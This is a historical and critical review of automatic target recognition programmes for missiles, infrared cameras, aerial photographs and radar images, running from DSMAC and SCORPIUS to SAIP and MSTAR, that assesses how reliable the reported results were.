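Planners had to deal with such errors before launch. They looked for parts of a scene that would change, measured how much of the area those parts covered, and estimated how far the match score would fall.

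At night the missile lit the ground with a powerful strobe, but this did not reproduce the shadows in a daytime reference picture. High overcast also removed shadows. Photographing the same place without shadows required a cloud that blocked the sun but not the camera, so analysts instead blended the shadows into their surroundings on a screen, reduced both versions to black and white, and counted the cells that differed. Irani and Christ acknowledged that this was subjective. For shadows that moved during the day, analysts calculated the height of buildings and trees from the length of their shadows and the sun's elevation.

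In one test, software compared pictures of a city district with many trees before and after the leaves fell. So many cells changed that a reference made in summer was unlikely to work reliably in winter. Analysts checked references against new reconnaissance at planned intervals and replaced outdated ones.

Irani and Christ do not discuss snow. Snow could make a field lighter than the road beside it when it had been darker before, which would reverse the cells. A new photograph would reveal the problem only if taken after the snow fell.

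The planning software combined these estimates into a probability that DSMAC would give a correct position, and analysts could restrict when the missile used a scene or look for another one. The estimates were rough. For one scene, the model predicted that errors in scale, rotation and position would lower the match score by 2% on average, but test flights showed a loss of 8%. The model seems to have offset this error by overstating the loss from electronic noise. It also gave every part of a scene at least an even chance of matching, although some areas never matched in the test flights.

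### The record in 1991

Planners used a refined version of this software for the Tomahawk strikes on Iraq in 1991. In 1995 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programmes for Congress, reported in *Cruise Missiles* that the Tomahawks had hit their aim points at rates approaching those of manned precision aircraft such as the F-117A stealth fighter. The report relied on studies by the Center for Naval Analyses and the Defense Intelligence Agency and on GAO's own analysis of Air Force survey data.

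GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) weakened that comparison two years later. It concluded that many postwar claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon, including claims about the Tomahawk and the F-117, were exaggerated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

Even a trustworthy hit rate would measure the performance of the whole missile rather than DSMAC alone. A Tomahawk can miss because of a mechanical fault or wrong target coordinates, and it may still hit after one failed scene match if another fix succeeds. Irani and Christ give no success rate for DSMAC in the war, so the evidence for its reliability comes mainly from test flights and the missile's overall performance.

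### Recognising vehicles by their heat

The second line of work used forward-looking infrared (FLIR) cameras, which produce thermal video. Bhanu (1986), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, surveyed the methods and gave two examples of systems that incorporated them, the LANTIRN night-targeting equipment for aircraft and the Aquila drone. After smoothing out noise, most programs worked in four steps:

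1. Find hot regions. A contrast filter, similar to Cornell's, marks each small window that differs enough from its surroundings. If the distance is known, the program can make that window the size of a vehicle.
2. Outline the object. The program decides which pixels belong to the candidate and which to the background. The program in Lin (1983), in *Statistical Approach For Forward Looking Infrared (FLIR) Target Classification*, chose a separate brightness threshold for each candidate, at the level where its area changed least.
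3. Measure features. These might include the ratio of height to length, the ratio of area to perimeter, brightness and texture.
4. Classify. The measurements place the object at a point in an abstract space with one dimension for each feature. The program compares that point with those of known vehicles and picks the nearest or most probable type.

As with the three-stage radar system at Lincoln Laboratory, a target missed in the first step was lost. A target that was detected could still be misclassified if its outline was wrong. Bhanu considered it common for a vehicle to be partly hotter and partly colder than its background. If a tank 7 m long and 2.4 m high stands side-on with only the rear 3 m warm, the outline may take in just the warm part, which reduces the ratio of length to height from 2.9 to 1.25. The classifier receives only such measurements, not the picture, so even the best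 one cannot tell the tank from a small truck that produces the same measurements.

The losses from each stage also multiply. If the program detects 80% of tanks, draws a usable outline for 80% of those, and correctly classifies 80% of what remains, it correctly classifies 51% of the tanks overall. A perfect classifier would raise this only to 64%.

This holds for a chain that runs in one direction, but a later step can repair an earlier error if it goes back to the image or brings in new information. In one of Bhanu's examples, the window filter missed a moving vehicle, but a program that compared two successive frames found it. In the late 1980s, designers also began to replace the outline and feature steps with templates, stored pictures of each vehicle. The program adjusted these for size and angle and compared them directly with the image. This eliminated errors from the outline step,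 but the program still had to find the right region first.

### What the Army's tests found

The Army tested more than 75 target recognisers from the early 1980s onwards, many of them at the Night Vision Laboratory. Ratches, Walters and colleagues reviewed the results in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition* (1997). In the early tests, the recognisers detected no more than 70% of targets, even when there was little clutter. They were hardly better than random guessing at telling tanks, personnel carriers and trucks apart, and their false alarm rates were unacceptable in all but the easiest scenes.

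The laboratory's published progress chart shows good detection in 1984 and 1986 on images that contained no clutter. The testers had removed it because the programs produced too many false alarms. The tests included clutter again in 1988, when the first template matchers appeared, and detection later reached about 80% in low to medium clutter.

Much of this testing used a 1:400 scale model landscape. Staff painted the vehicles, rocks and trees by hand to imitate their heat, filmed them with a television camera and reversed black and white in the images. Ratches and colleagues report several experiments in which recognisers performed statistically the same on these images and on equivalent thermal ones. However, they intended the model for comparing programs under repeatable conditions, not for predicting performance in the field.

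In the most informative test, people and software analyzed the same low-clutter images. The table shows the averages. The last two rows count only vehicles the person or program had detected.

| Measure | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 69% | 68% |
| False alarms per square degree of view | 8.2 | 0.23 |
| Correct choice among three vehicle types | 71% | 66% |
| Correct choice among eight vehicle models | 29% | 59% |

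A report of the detection rates alone would have put the software level with people. Its false alarm rate was 35 times higher. In an image 4 degrees wide and 3 degrees high, that means about 98 false alarms from the software and 3 from a person. (These rates depend on the angle of view and cannot be converted to false alarms per square kilometre without the distance and viewing geometry.)

The software also did much worse when it had to name the vehicle's model. It found and correctly named about 20% of the vehicles, compared with 40% for people, based on the combined average rates for detection and naming. It named the M60 tank correctly only 17% of the time, and more often called it an M163, an anti-aircraft gun on a personnel carrier's chassis. People named the M60 correctly 77% of the time.

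In a separate test of a template matcher, heavier clutter cut the best achievable detection rate by up to 40%. The laboratory had no objective measure of clutter, so trained observers graded each scene as low, medium or high. The right grade also depended on the target, since a desert full of cacti is a hard place to find people in infrared but an easy place to find vehicles.

Bhanu had found a similar gap between tests and use. Developers reported good results on very small sets of images, but their programs produced many false alarms in practice. One comparison of outlining methods used 51 images, each 128 pixels square. Bhanu recommended 10 to 200 examples of every target at every angle in every scenario. For eight vehicles, twelve angles and ten scenarios, that would be 9,600 to 192,000 images.

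GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign*, the full version of the 1997 audit, found that the sensors meant to identify targets and guide weapons in bad weather were less capable than the Pentagon had reported, or did not work at all, at higher altitudes or in cloud, smoke, dust or high humidity.

### How much did a known scene help?

The obvious explanation for DSMAC's greater success is that planners could choose the place and check it beforehand, which nobody could do for a moving vehicle on unknown ground. Studies from the period give this some support. *Image Correlation*, a RAND study of map matching by Bailey, Blackwell and colleagues, showed how to calculate an approximate lower limit on the chance of a correct match, and simulations largely confirmed its equations. Ratches and colleagues had no comparable method for vehicles. They found little correlation between the known measures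 of an image and how well a recogniser performed on it, so developers could find out whether a program worked only by testing it.

DSMAC's own failures are better evidence because the method stayed the same. A summer reference scene was unlikely to work in winter, even with the same camera, filter and scoring as a reference that worked. The only difference was how closely the stored scene agreed with the real one. Scene matching was also unreliable without an up-to-date check.

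DSMAC had other advantages besides prior knowledge of the scene. It used a pattern spread over the whole frame and could tolerate many wrong cells, while a vehicle recogniser had to recognise one small object. It could also check its results against inertial data. As long as the missile was roughly on course, the correct position was somewhere in the reference, so DSMAC only had to find that position, while a vehicle recogniser also had to determine whether a target was present. Block IIA far outperformed Block II by making better use of several frames, without requiring better scenes.

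The main difficulty was that neither the background nor the vehicle's heat pattern was known in advance. The vehicle's movement matters less than the explanation suggests, since a parked tank in an unfamiliar field presents the same problem. Movement can even help, as it did in Bhanu's two-frame example.

Choosing scenes in advance also limited where and how quickly the Navy could use the Tomahawk. In 1991, GAO listed planning time among the missile's limitations and reported that the desert terrain made it hard to use. Open desert has few of the lasting contrasts that a scene matcher needs.

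Vehicle recognisers could gain some of the same advantage when they had information about the ground. In another of Bhanu's examples, a filter marked many possible targets in an infrared image, and the program picked out the three real ones by searching along the side of a road. This method works only when the vehicles are near roads.

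## Model-based image analysis for intelligence agencies, 1975–1997

From the mid-1970s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term research for the Pentagon, paid for attempts to give computers far more knowledge of a scene than the location of its roads. This knowledge included the shape of an aircraft, the layout of an airfield and the position of the camera.

DARPA called this work its image understanding programme, which ranged from sensor chips to complete recognition systems. The proceedings of one of its meetings, *Image Understanding Workshop*, include a Honeywell method for removing noise from a target screener's images and "A Model Based Vision System", a paper by Rodney Brooks and colleagues.

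### ACRONYM: predicting what the camera should see

A model-based system starts from a three-dimensional description of the object, rather than learning from example pictures as the perceptron did. It calculates how the object should look from the camera's position, then checks the image for that appearance.

*The ACRONYM Model-Based Vision System* (Brooks and colleagues, 1979) described an early system for model-based image analysis. The user could describe a class of objects or a particular member of it. Rules turned the description into a summary of the shapes expected from a given viewpoint. A matching program then looked for those shapes in an image that other software had reduced to simple parts.

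Airliners make a convenient example. Suppose a camera photographs an airport from directly overhead at 1 m per pixel. The aircraft on the ground include the Boeing 747, about 71 m long with a 60 m wingspan, and the Lockheed TriStar, about 54 m long with a 47 m wingspan. One cycle of prediction and matching could then run as follows:

1. The user describes an airliner as a long tube with a wing swept back from each side, and gives a range of sizes.
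2. The rules predict a strip 54 to 71 pixels long and 6 or 7 wide, with a thinner strip leaving each side at an angle.
3. The matcher compares this prediction with the strips in the image. A stretch of service road may pass as a fuselage, but it has no wings, so the matcher rejects it.
4. A partial match narrows the next prediction. If the fuselage is 54 pixels long, the wings should span 47 pixels and not 60. If they do, the aircraft is probably a TriStar.

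The last step works only if the software has the correct scale for the picture. Both aircraft are slightly less than 1.2 times as long as they are wide, so their proportions hardly distinguish them. Their sizes do, but a scale error of about 12% could make either one appear halfway between the two in size.

This approach avoided two of the perceptron's problems. A perceptron needed training on each position, angle and size of an object, whereas software can calculate all of those views from a single geometric model, including views nobody has photographed. This matters to an intelligence agency with only a few pictures of a new bomber. Also, because a hand-built model is not trained on pictures, it cannot pick up spurious cues from them.

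However, the matcher could only work with the shapes the earlier software produced. If glare broke the outline of a fuselage into two short pieces, neither piece would fit the prediction. Looser matching would accept the broken outline, but also more service roads.

### SCORPIUS and the Strategic Computing programme

DARPA tested model-based vision on a larger scale in its Strategic Computing programme, which spent more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, describes the plan as a pyramid. Better chips and computers at the bottom would make better software possible, the software would support military applications such as interpreting photographs, and the whole effort would lead to machine intelligence at the top.

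SCORPIUS, short for Strategic Computing Object-directed Reconnaissance Parallel-processing Image Understanding System, was meant to screen aerial and satellite photographs for objects such as ships, tanks, buildings and depots. The project began in July 1985 and built on research dating from 1981. In this phase, it concentrated on submarines at naval bases and bombers at airfields. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA originally commissioned, the CIA's Office of Research and Development shared the cost.

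Submarines and bombers were favourable targets. At 1 m per pixel, a submarine 150 m long and 12 m wide fills up to 1,800 pixels, while a tank fills about 25. Submarines in port lie at piers and bombers usually stand on paved parking areas, so the designers knew in advance where to look and what the background would be. Even excellent results at such places would be weak evidence that the same methods could find tanks in a forest.

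#### The parallel computers

Ordinary computers of the 1980s were not powerful enough to match models against large photographs, so DARPA expected SCORPIUS to benefit from two of the parallel computers it was sponsoring. One of these, the Connection Machine, had up to 65,536 simple processors, which all carried out the same instruction at once on different data. If they shared a photograph of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels equally, each would handle about 1,500 pixels. This design suits tasks such as finding edges, where every pixel needs the same calculation.

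Matching is less uniform, because one part of an airfield may contain dozens of candidates and another none. The Butterfly suited this stage better because each of its processors could run its own program.

After Congress cut defence research in the mid-1980s, the hardware programme ran short of money and DARPA bought far fewer of the experimental machines than it had planned. Roland and Shiman write that this held back software development for the machines. They list the battle management and robot vehicle projects, but not SCORPIUS, among those that did not get the computers they expected.

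More computing power might not have been enough anyway. Salisbury concludes that Strategic Computing's vision programs made progress on specific applications but could not interpret images as quickly or accurately as people. A vision system DARPA's contractors developed to steer a vehicle, for instance, could not be adapted for use in a factory.

#### Success or failure?

Reports on SCORPIUS called it a success. Onishi (1991), in the final report, *SCORPIUS*, wrote that the project was successfully completed in September 1990 and had demonstrated automated analysis of aerial images in a real application. Bohling and O'Connor (1991), in *Computer vision systems*, were somewhat more cautious. They wrote that sensors were producing images faster than analysts' tools were improving, and that SCORPIUS had demonstrated the concept that model-based vision could correct this imbalance. Gee (1991)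 used the word "successful" in the title of a paper on the project's lessons.

Neither Onishi's summary nor Bohling and O'Connor's gives a detection rate, a false alarm rate or a running time. Without those figures, "success" could mean that the system found nearly every bomber, or only that it ran to completion on a few selected photographs.

According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA expected SCORPIUS to prove that software could feasibly automate the interpretation of photographs, not to deliver a finished product. The contractors could therefore meet their goal without giving analysts anything usable. Roland and Shiman also write that by early 1990, DARPA's wider research on machine vision had made progress but had produced no breakthrough and no comprehensive vision system.

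DARPA's own managers had lost confidence by then. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over its computing office in 1987, thought that artificial intelligence needed new ideas and that money could not buy them. He compared the existing approach to trying to row to the moon. His office cut its spending on artificial intelligence and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. It contributed only $1 million to SCORPIUS in 1989 and was due to stop funding it by 1990.

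The funding cut is weak evidence about how well SCORPIUS worked, because Schwartz objected to the whole approach and a demonstration project has to end at some point. The system may also have had other funding, since the CIA was paying for part of it.

It is unclear whether SCORPIUS ever entered regular service. DARPA then started another, narrower project for the intelligence agencies, which suggests that SCORPIUS had not solved the problem.

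DARPA's parallel radar project, ADRIES (Advanced Digital Radar Imagery Exploitation System), was jointly funded with the Army and Air Force. One part screened the images for military targets and another used geometric models to identify them. DARPA combined screening and recognition again in the 1990s in SAIP, a system to help analysts search radar images.

### RADIUS: a model of the site

Barry Boehm, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in November 1989, funded a few small applications with well-defined tasks. One was RADIUS, the Research and Development Image Understanding System. Roland and Shiman describe it as more limited than SCORPIUS because it would work interactively with human specialists "instead of attempting to replace them".

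They suggest two motives for the change: earlier projects had exposed the limits of artificial intelligence, and Strategic Computing was nearing the end of its ten years, when it might have to show what it had achieved with its $1 billion. Newman (1993) gave a more practical reason, that automating selected parts of the work would first relieve analysts of some tedium and then speed them up.

The method was called model-supported exploitation, "exploitation" being the intelligence agencies' word for extracting information from images. ACRONYM had used a model of the object. RADIUS added a model of the place, which could be a port, an airfield or a factory that analysts photographed again and again. *Site Model Supported Monitoring of Aerial Images* describes the main steps, which begin once someone has built a three-dimensional model of the site:

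1. The software aligns the new photograph with the site model.
2. It marks the regions that matter to the analyst's question, such as a parking lot beside a barracks.
3. It searches those regions for objects of the right size, shape and orientation, and with the right shadow. It derives these requirements from what is known about the photograph.

#### Why the model needs heights

A flat map would not be good enough for the first step, because tall objects shift position when the camera looks at an angle. A roof at height h, seen from an angle θ away from the vertical, appears displaced along the ground by

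displacement = h × tan θ

For a roof 20 m high and an angle of 30°, the displacement is about 12 m, or 23 pixels at 0.5 m per pixel. Software using a flat map could search the barracks roof for vehicles, or wrongly detect the displaced roof as a new building.

The same building hides a strip of ground about 12 m wide behind it. With a three-dimensional model, software can calculate which part of the parking lot was hidden from the camera, so that an analyst does not assume that part is empty.

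The working software for this was the RADIUS Common Development Environment. *The Radius Common Development Environment* (Heller and Quam, 1997) explains that the software's first prototype was a mapping program from SRI, the institute that had built Minos II in the 1960s. Researchers could use the software to try out their own image-analysis programs on two- and three-dimensional models of a site.

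#### Asking a smaller question

The analyst could also specify what counted as a significant change. Under one scheme, the analyst filled in a "quick-look profile" for the site, and the system selected programs to check for those changes. The same group developed programs to count vehicles in parking lots and along roads, and to monitor convoys and railway wagons. This came close to what NPIC's managers had hoped for in 1963, when they wanted machines to screen out photographs in which nothing had changed.

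Restricting the search makes a poor detector much more useful. A detector that makes 10 false detections per square kilometre would average only one in every ten photographs of a one-hectare parking lot. If the lot held 20 vehicles and the detector found 80% of them, more than 99% of its detections would be correct.

A real lot would probably be harder than this, because crates, sheds and shipping containers resemble vehicles more than open fields do. The analyst would also learn only that vehicles were present, not whether any were tanks. Still, a sudden increase from 5 to 16 vehicles may be enough reason for a person to look.

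RADIUS could help only where a site model existed. It could not search unfamiliar country for mobile missile launchers, and it would need a new model before it could monitor a newly discovered base. An outdated model could produce false reports of change, just as an outdated reference picture could cause navigation errors in a Tomahawk missile.

Building the models also took work. Strat and Hoogs (1996), in *RADIUS-related research programs*, reported that the agency was sponsoring five institutions, mainly to automate building site models and detecting changes. If a model took eight hours to build and then saved an analyst five minutes on each photograph, it would take 96 photographs to recover the time spent building it. That is about three months for a site photographed every day, but 48 years for one photographed twice a year.

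The RADIUS project reached a trial with users. VisionBib, a bibliography of computer vision, lists K. W. Unger's 1997 paper "User Evaluation of the RADIUS Testbed System". A useful trial of such a tool has to measure the analyst's total time, including the time spent building models and correcting alignments, and count the vehicles found and missed.

Keeping an analyst in charge protects against missed targets only if the analyst also checks some of the photographs in which the software reported no change.

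### The NRO's missile-launcher network

Intelligence agencies continued to pursue programs that learned from examples. By the mid-1990s the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, had a neural network for finding missile launchers in satellite photographs of Russian forests. Like the perceptron, a neural network learns by adjusting weights.

*Meet the American spies who helped mammograms save more lives* (German, 2026) bases its account on interviews with Jeffrey Harris, then the NRO's director, and Sam Grant, a physicist who worked on the project. Harris recalled that sharp-edged objects such as launchers were almost always near roads, which appeared in the photographs as long lines. The network learned this pattern, which helped it find launchers partly hidden by trees.

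Roads were a sensible cue, because a heavy launcher needs firm ground and a way in. But a logging truck on a forest track also has sharp edges and stands on a road, and a missile crew could weaken the cue by hiding in a clearing some distance from the road. Harris and Grant gave German no detection rate or false alarm rate for launchers, so there is no way to tell how much these problems mattered.

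The only performance figure comes from a different task, detecting breast cancer. In 1994 Susan Blumenthal, a senior health official, asked the CIA's director whether intelligence technology could help with this. Massachusetts General Hospital supplied about 200,000 mammograms, many from women known to have cancer, and the NRO's researchers ran them through the network. Small calcium deposits are more likely to indicate cancer when they cluster along a milk duct, and Harris said the ducts looked to the software like dirt roads through a forest.

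Grant recalled that false positives fell by 15% when the hospital tried a version of the software as a second reader alongside its doctors. Whether this was an improvement depends on how many cancers they found, since a higher threshold for calling a case positive could also have reduced false positives. The figure doesn't measure the software's performance on its own, and it comes from one participant's memory some thirty years later.

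Two official accounts describe a different technique, and neither mentions a neural network. NRO's *Spy Satellite Processing Helps Combat Breast Cancer* (1996) says the agency's software aligned images of the same place from different dates so that analysts could find changes. Medical researchers had combined this software with their own diagnostic software, and the article reports a significant improvement in detecting tumours and fewer false alarms, but gives no numbers. CIA's *How Missile Detection Technology Helps Fight Breast Cancer* (2018) likewise describes subtracting one mammogram from another to leave only the differences.

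The accounts may describe separate parts of the same effort. Grant and Oleson (1997), in *Dual Use of Intelligence Technologies*, write that the CIA, the NRO and the intelligence community's central management staff were contributing to the research, and that officials had found $375,000 for it by April 1995. A government announcement from September 1996, reproduced by ScienceBlog (1996), still called clinical trials the "crucial next step". The 15% reduction therefore probably came from a small pilot study or later work, and it is uncertain how much of it was due to the network that had searched for launchers.

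## Radar image recognition: SAIP and MSTAR, 1991–2000

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from trucks that could leave a launch site within minutes. Coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of these launchers. After the war, the Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey could not confirm that any had been destroyed. It concluded that most of the objects aircrews had hit were probably decoys or other vehicles, such as tanker trucks, that looked the same on their sensors.

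The RADIUS project's site models could not have solved this problem, because the launchers were hidden somewhere in a large area of desert, not at a known base. Radar could cover such an area at night and through cloud, but someone still had to find the launchers in the images. The Pentagon's Warbreaker programme sought ways to locate and destroy mobile targets such as Scud launchers, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed its three-stage recognition system to search the images for them.

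### How the Lincoln Laboratory system worked

Novak and colleagues tested the 1993 version on images with a resolution of about 0.3 m. It worked in three steps:

1. **Find bright points.** To save time, the software first scans the scene at a coarser 1 m. It compares each point with 80 cells in a square frame around it, far enough out to leave a gap for the target itself. If the point has brightness X, and the cells have mean m and standard deviation s, the point becomes a candidate when (X − m) / s exceeds a threshold K.
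2. **Reject natural objects.** The software cuts out a full-resolution square about 37 m wide around each candidate, then slides and turns a vehicle-sized rectangle until it encloses as much of the echo as possible. It measures how much the brightness varies inside the rectangle, how the brightest points are arranged, and what share of the echo comes from the brightest 5% of them. A vehicle returns much of its echo from a few very bright points, while trees and bushes spread it more evenly.
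3. **Match templates.** Most buildings and bridges pass step 2, so the software compares each remaining candidate with stored pictures of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer. It has 72 pictures of each, one for every 5° of rotation. The best match supplies the label, but if no match scores at least 0.7, the software rejects the candidate as clutter.

Step 1 resembles the contrast filter that Cornell's researchers had used on photographs thirty years earlier. Suppose the threshold K is 3.5 and a vehicle has a brightness of 22. On smooth grass with a mean brightness of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, the vehicle scores 4 and passes. In rough scrub with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 5, it scores 2 and the software misses it.

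Engineers call this a "constant false alarm rate" detector, but the rate stays constant only if clutter brightness follows a normal distribution, and in high-resolution radar images it typically does not.

The 1993 test included 177 uncamouflaged vehicles and 162 under radar camouflage.

| After this step | False alarms per sq km | Uncamouflaged vehicles detected | Camouflaged vehicles detected |
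|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness test | 30 | 100% | 82% |
| Rejection of natural objects | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Template matching | 0.3 | 100% | 70% |

The 100% scores on uncamouflaged vehicles are not evidence of reliability, because the designers had built the system from the same images and set its thresholds to get every one right. The camouflaged vehicles were the real test, and the system gave the correct type for 85% of those that passed all three steps. It therefore found and correctly named about 60% of all the camouflaged vehicles. The final false alarm rate is also uncertain, because it amounts to only one or two false alarms over 5 square kilometres.

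These results depended on an unusually capable radar, which sent and received waves in both horizontal and vertical polarisation. Combining the channels reduced speckle and made man-made objects stand out. With only the horizontal channel and the same false alarm rates, final detection of camouflaged vehicles fell from 70% to 24%.

### SAIP: putting the system before analysts

DARPA's Semi-Automated Imagery Intelligence (IMINT) Processing project, known as SAIP, combined Lincoln Laboratory's software with programs from several companies. Its designers expected the images to come from Global Hawk, a high-altitude drone whose radar would cover 140,000 square kilometres a day at 1 m resolution.

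The hunt for missile launchers also determined how fast SAIP had to be. *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation* (Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues, 1998) cites studies which found that an analyst's report had to go out less than five minutes after the radar imaged a launcher. The designers allowed two minutes for the computers and two for the analyst. A new scene would arrive about every minute, so two analysts sharing the work could average two minutes per scene.

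In their 1997 paper on SAIP, Novak and colleagues wrote that seven analysts and a supervisor typically needed about thirty minutes to produce a target report, and that SAIP let two analysts and a supervisor do it in five. That would reduce the work from 240 person-minutes to 15. However, five minutes was the design requirement, and the paper describes no timed trial. Sisterson and colleagues put the delay in existing systems at five to fifteen minutes, which would make the improvement much smaller.

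SAIP supplemented the three steps with checks that took account of the terrain, looked for changes since earlier images of the same place, and compared groups of detections with the known deployment patterns of units such as tank battalions. For each candidate, the analyst saw an enlarged image, the most likely types with their confidence values, and the templates that had matched best. Sisterson and colleagues explained that the work was divided this way because algorithms could examine large volumes of imagery but could take little account of context, while analysts understood context but could not keep up with so much imagery for long.

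#### Detection and false alarms

Novak and colleagues tested the three basic steps, without most of the added checks, on 1,528 vehicle images and 30 square kilometres of clutter at 1 m resolution. The first step, a brightness test, detected 95% of the vehicles with 30 false alarms per square kilometre. The second step reduced the detection rate to 90% and false alarms to one per square kilometre. The third step, template matching, reduced the detection rate to 80% and false alarms to 0.1 per square kilometre.

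The last rate is based on only three false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.3 per square kilometre, even for similar ground. The 1,528 images also appear to show only six vehicles, each from about 255 directions, so they provide little evidence about results for other vehicles.

At a rate of 0.1, Global Hawk's daily coverage would produce 14,000 false detections, or about ten a minute. Checking each one for 30 seconds would require five minutes of analyst time every minute, but the two analysts could provide only two. SAIP therefore needed its extra checks, or a higher threshold that would miss more vehicles.

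False alarm rates could also be much higher on other ground. In a larger set of images shown by Sisterson and colleagues, the brightness test averaged 170 false alarms per square kilometre, almost six times the rate in Novak's test, and produced several hundred in some places. Different thresholds may account for part of this gap. The rate varied far more than it would by chance alone, so analysts could not use an average to predict how many false alarms to expect from the next scene.

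#### Recognition at different resolutions

Novak and colleagues also measured how well the template matcher, which had templates for ten vehicle types, identified vehicles that had already been located. Averaged over the test vehicles, it was correct for 93.9% of images at 0.3 m resolution, 84.1% at 0.5 m and 45.4% at 1 m.

This drop fits a rule of thumb from *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998) that a target usually has to cover at least 50 to 100 pixels. A tank fills about 100 pixels at 0.5 m resolution but only 25 at 1 m. The coarse images that let Global Hawk search a whole country were therefore poor for recognition. SAIP's designers let analysts send the radar back for a 0.3 m image, but a launcher might have left by then.

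They also used software to sharpen the coarse images, which raised the score at 1 m from 45.4% to 73.4%. Sharpening took too much computing to run on every possible match, so SAIP first compared each candidate with unsharpened templates, kept the five most likely types, and sharpened the image only for the final choice. This made recognition about thirty times faster and lowered the score to 70.0%.

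In some of the remaining errors, the system mistook friendly vehicles for enemy ones. Of 392 images of the American M2 fighting vehicle, the faster version labelled 31 as T-72s and 4 as BMP-2s, both Soviet designs, an error rate of 9%. Such errors could lead to an attack on friendly troops if nobody checked the label. According to *An efficient multi-target SAR ATR algorithm* (1998), the enhanced version of SAIP had to recognise 20 types instead of 10, which gave every vehicle more types it could be mistaken for.

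#### The 1997 exercises

In March 1997 the developers used SAIP, installed in a military van, to observe the Army's Task Force XXI exercise in California. The following month they took it to Roving Sands, an exercise in New Mexico. A radar on a U-2 supplied the images. Sisterson and colleagues list seven flights in March and April, which produced 1,529 batches of images in almost 24 hours of collection, or about one batch a minute.

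According to the published account, the system ran reliably, kept up with the images and seemed to please the analysts. These results show that the computers were fast enough, but not whether the analysts met the five-minute limit or how many vehicles they found, missed or misidentified. Testing SAIP's main claim would have required timing analysts on the same images with and without the software and counting their errors, but the account gives no such comparison.

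The published detection and recognition scores came from images that another programme, MSTAR, had collected with an experimental radar from Sandia National Laboratories, not with the U-2's radar.

### MSTAR and the problem of changing vehicles

The Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme (MSTAR), run by DARPA and the Air Force, had a harder goal than SAIP. *MSTAR's extensible search engine and model-based inferencing toolkit* (Wissinger, Ristroph and colleagues, 1999) describes the goal as identifying ground targets at variable viewing angles, in any position and configuration, despite large differences between vehicles of the same type.

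Stored templates are badly suited to that goal. Dudgeon lists many changes that can alter a military vehicle's radar image, such as turning the turret, opening hatches, attaching fuel drums, toolboxes or towing cables, and adding a load or canvas roof to a truck. A tank with ten features that can each be in one of two states has 1,024 possible configurations. With 72 viewing directions for each configuration, a complete library would need 73,728 templates for that tank at a single downward viewing angle.

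MSTAR calculated the image it needed, as ACRONYM had done for aircraft in photographs. Diemunsch and Wissinger (1998), in *Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic target recognition*, name the four parts of the process: predict, extract, match and search. For example, the software might test whether a candidate is a T-72 facing north-east with its turret turned left. It predicts the radar echoes from a three-dimensional model of the tank, extracts the corresponding features from the real image and scores the match. It then searches for a better match by changing the vehicle type, direction or turret position.

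Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, considered it a key advantage that a model can represent a new situation without retraining, whereas stored examples work only for the situations in the library. But a model can only predict what its builders have included, so a fuel drum missing from the model still causes a mismatch. The search also takes time because the software has to try many combinations.

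#### The images

MSTAR needed images of known vehicles for testing. Sandia's airborne radar imaged a group of vehicles at Redstone Arsenal near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and others at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in November 1996. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, count 17,096 target images in the public release, all at a resolution of about 0.3 m.

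The public MSTAR images show only 23 individual objects of 11 types, including a bulldozer and a metal test shape. Eleven are T-72 tanks, three are BMP-2s, and every other type has a single example. Software trained on these images to recognize the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun therefore learns one particular vehicle, including its dents and fittings.

None of them is a Scud launcher. Lincoln Laboratory's published tests of 1993 and 1997 did not include one either, although the hunt for these launchers had helped to justify the work. A launcher is much longer than a tank and may be easier to detect, but the published tests did not measure whether the software could tell one from a tanker truck.

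#### The standard and extended tests

In the standard test, developers build their software on images taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal (the depression angle) and test it on images taken at 15°. The extended tests change more than this. The table compares them with the standard test and lists the limits of the public images.

| Condition | Standard test | Extended tests | Limits of the public images |
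|---|---|---|---|
| Depression angle | 17° for building, 15° for testing | 30° or 45° for testing | Only four types of vehicle at 30° and 45° |
| Version and equipment | Usually the same individual vehicle | Other versions, fuel drums, reactive armour | Almost all the variation is among T-72s |
| Moving parts | Normal position | Turned turrets, open hatches | Three vehicles, imaged at a different scene from their normal versions |
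| Hiding | None | Vehicle partly hidden | No partly hidden vehicles listed |

The last two limits make some extended results hard to interpret. If software does worse on tanks with turned turrets, the cause may be the turrets or the change of scene. To test partial hiding on the public images, researchers had to simulate it, for instance by deleting part of a vehicle.

The size of the change in depression angle matters because the length of the radar shadow depends on that angle. On flat ground, a vehicle of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan θ, where θ is the depression angle. For a tank 2.2 m high, the shadow is 8.2 m long at 15°, 7.2 m at 17°, 3.8 m at 30° and 2.2 m at 45°. The shadow lengthens by about a seventh in the standard test and shortens by more than two-thirds in the steepest extended test. At steeper angles the radar also illuminates more of the roof and less of the sides,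 which changes the bright points in the image.

Software that has simply memorised its training images will not necessarily pass the standard test, though. Dudgeon notes that a change of only a few degrees in viewing angle can greatly alter the speckle, even when the vehicle's shape looks much the same.

#### How changes affected the scores

*MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) drew on three years of regular, independent evaluations of MSTAR. The work helped develop measures of "extensibility", roughly how well a recogniser copes with conditions outside those it was built on, and "scalability", how well it copes with more types of target. An evaluation of this kind reports separate scores for each change, because a recogniser can fail under one change and still have a good average score.

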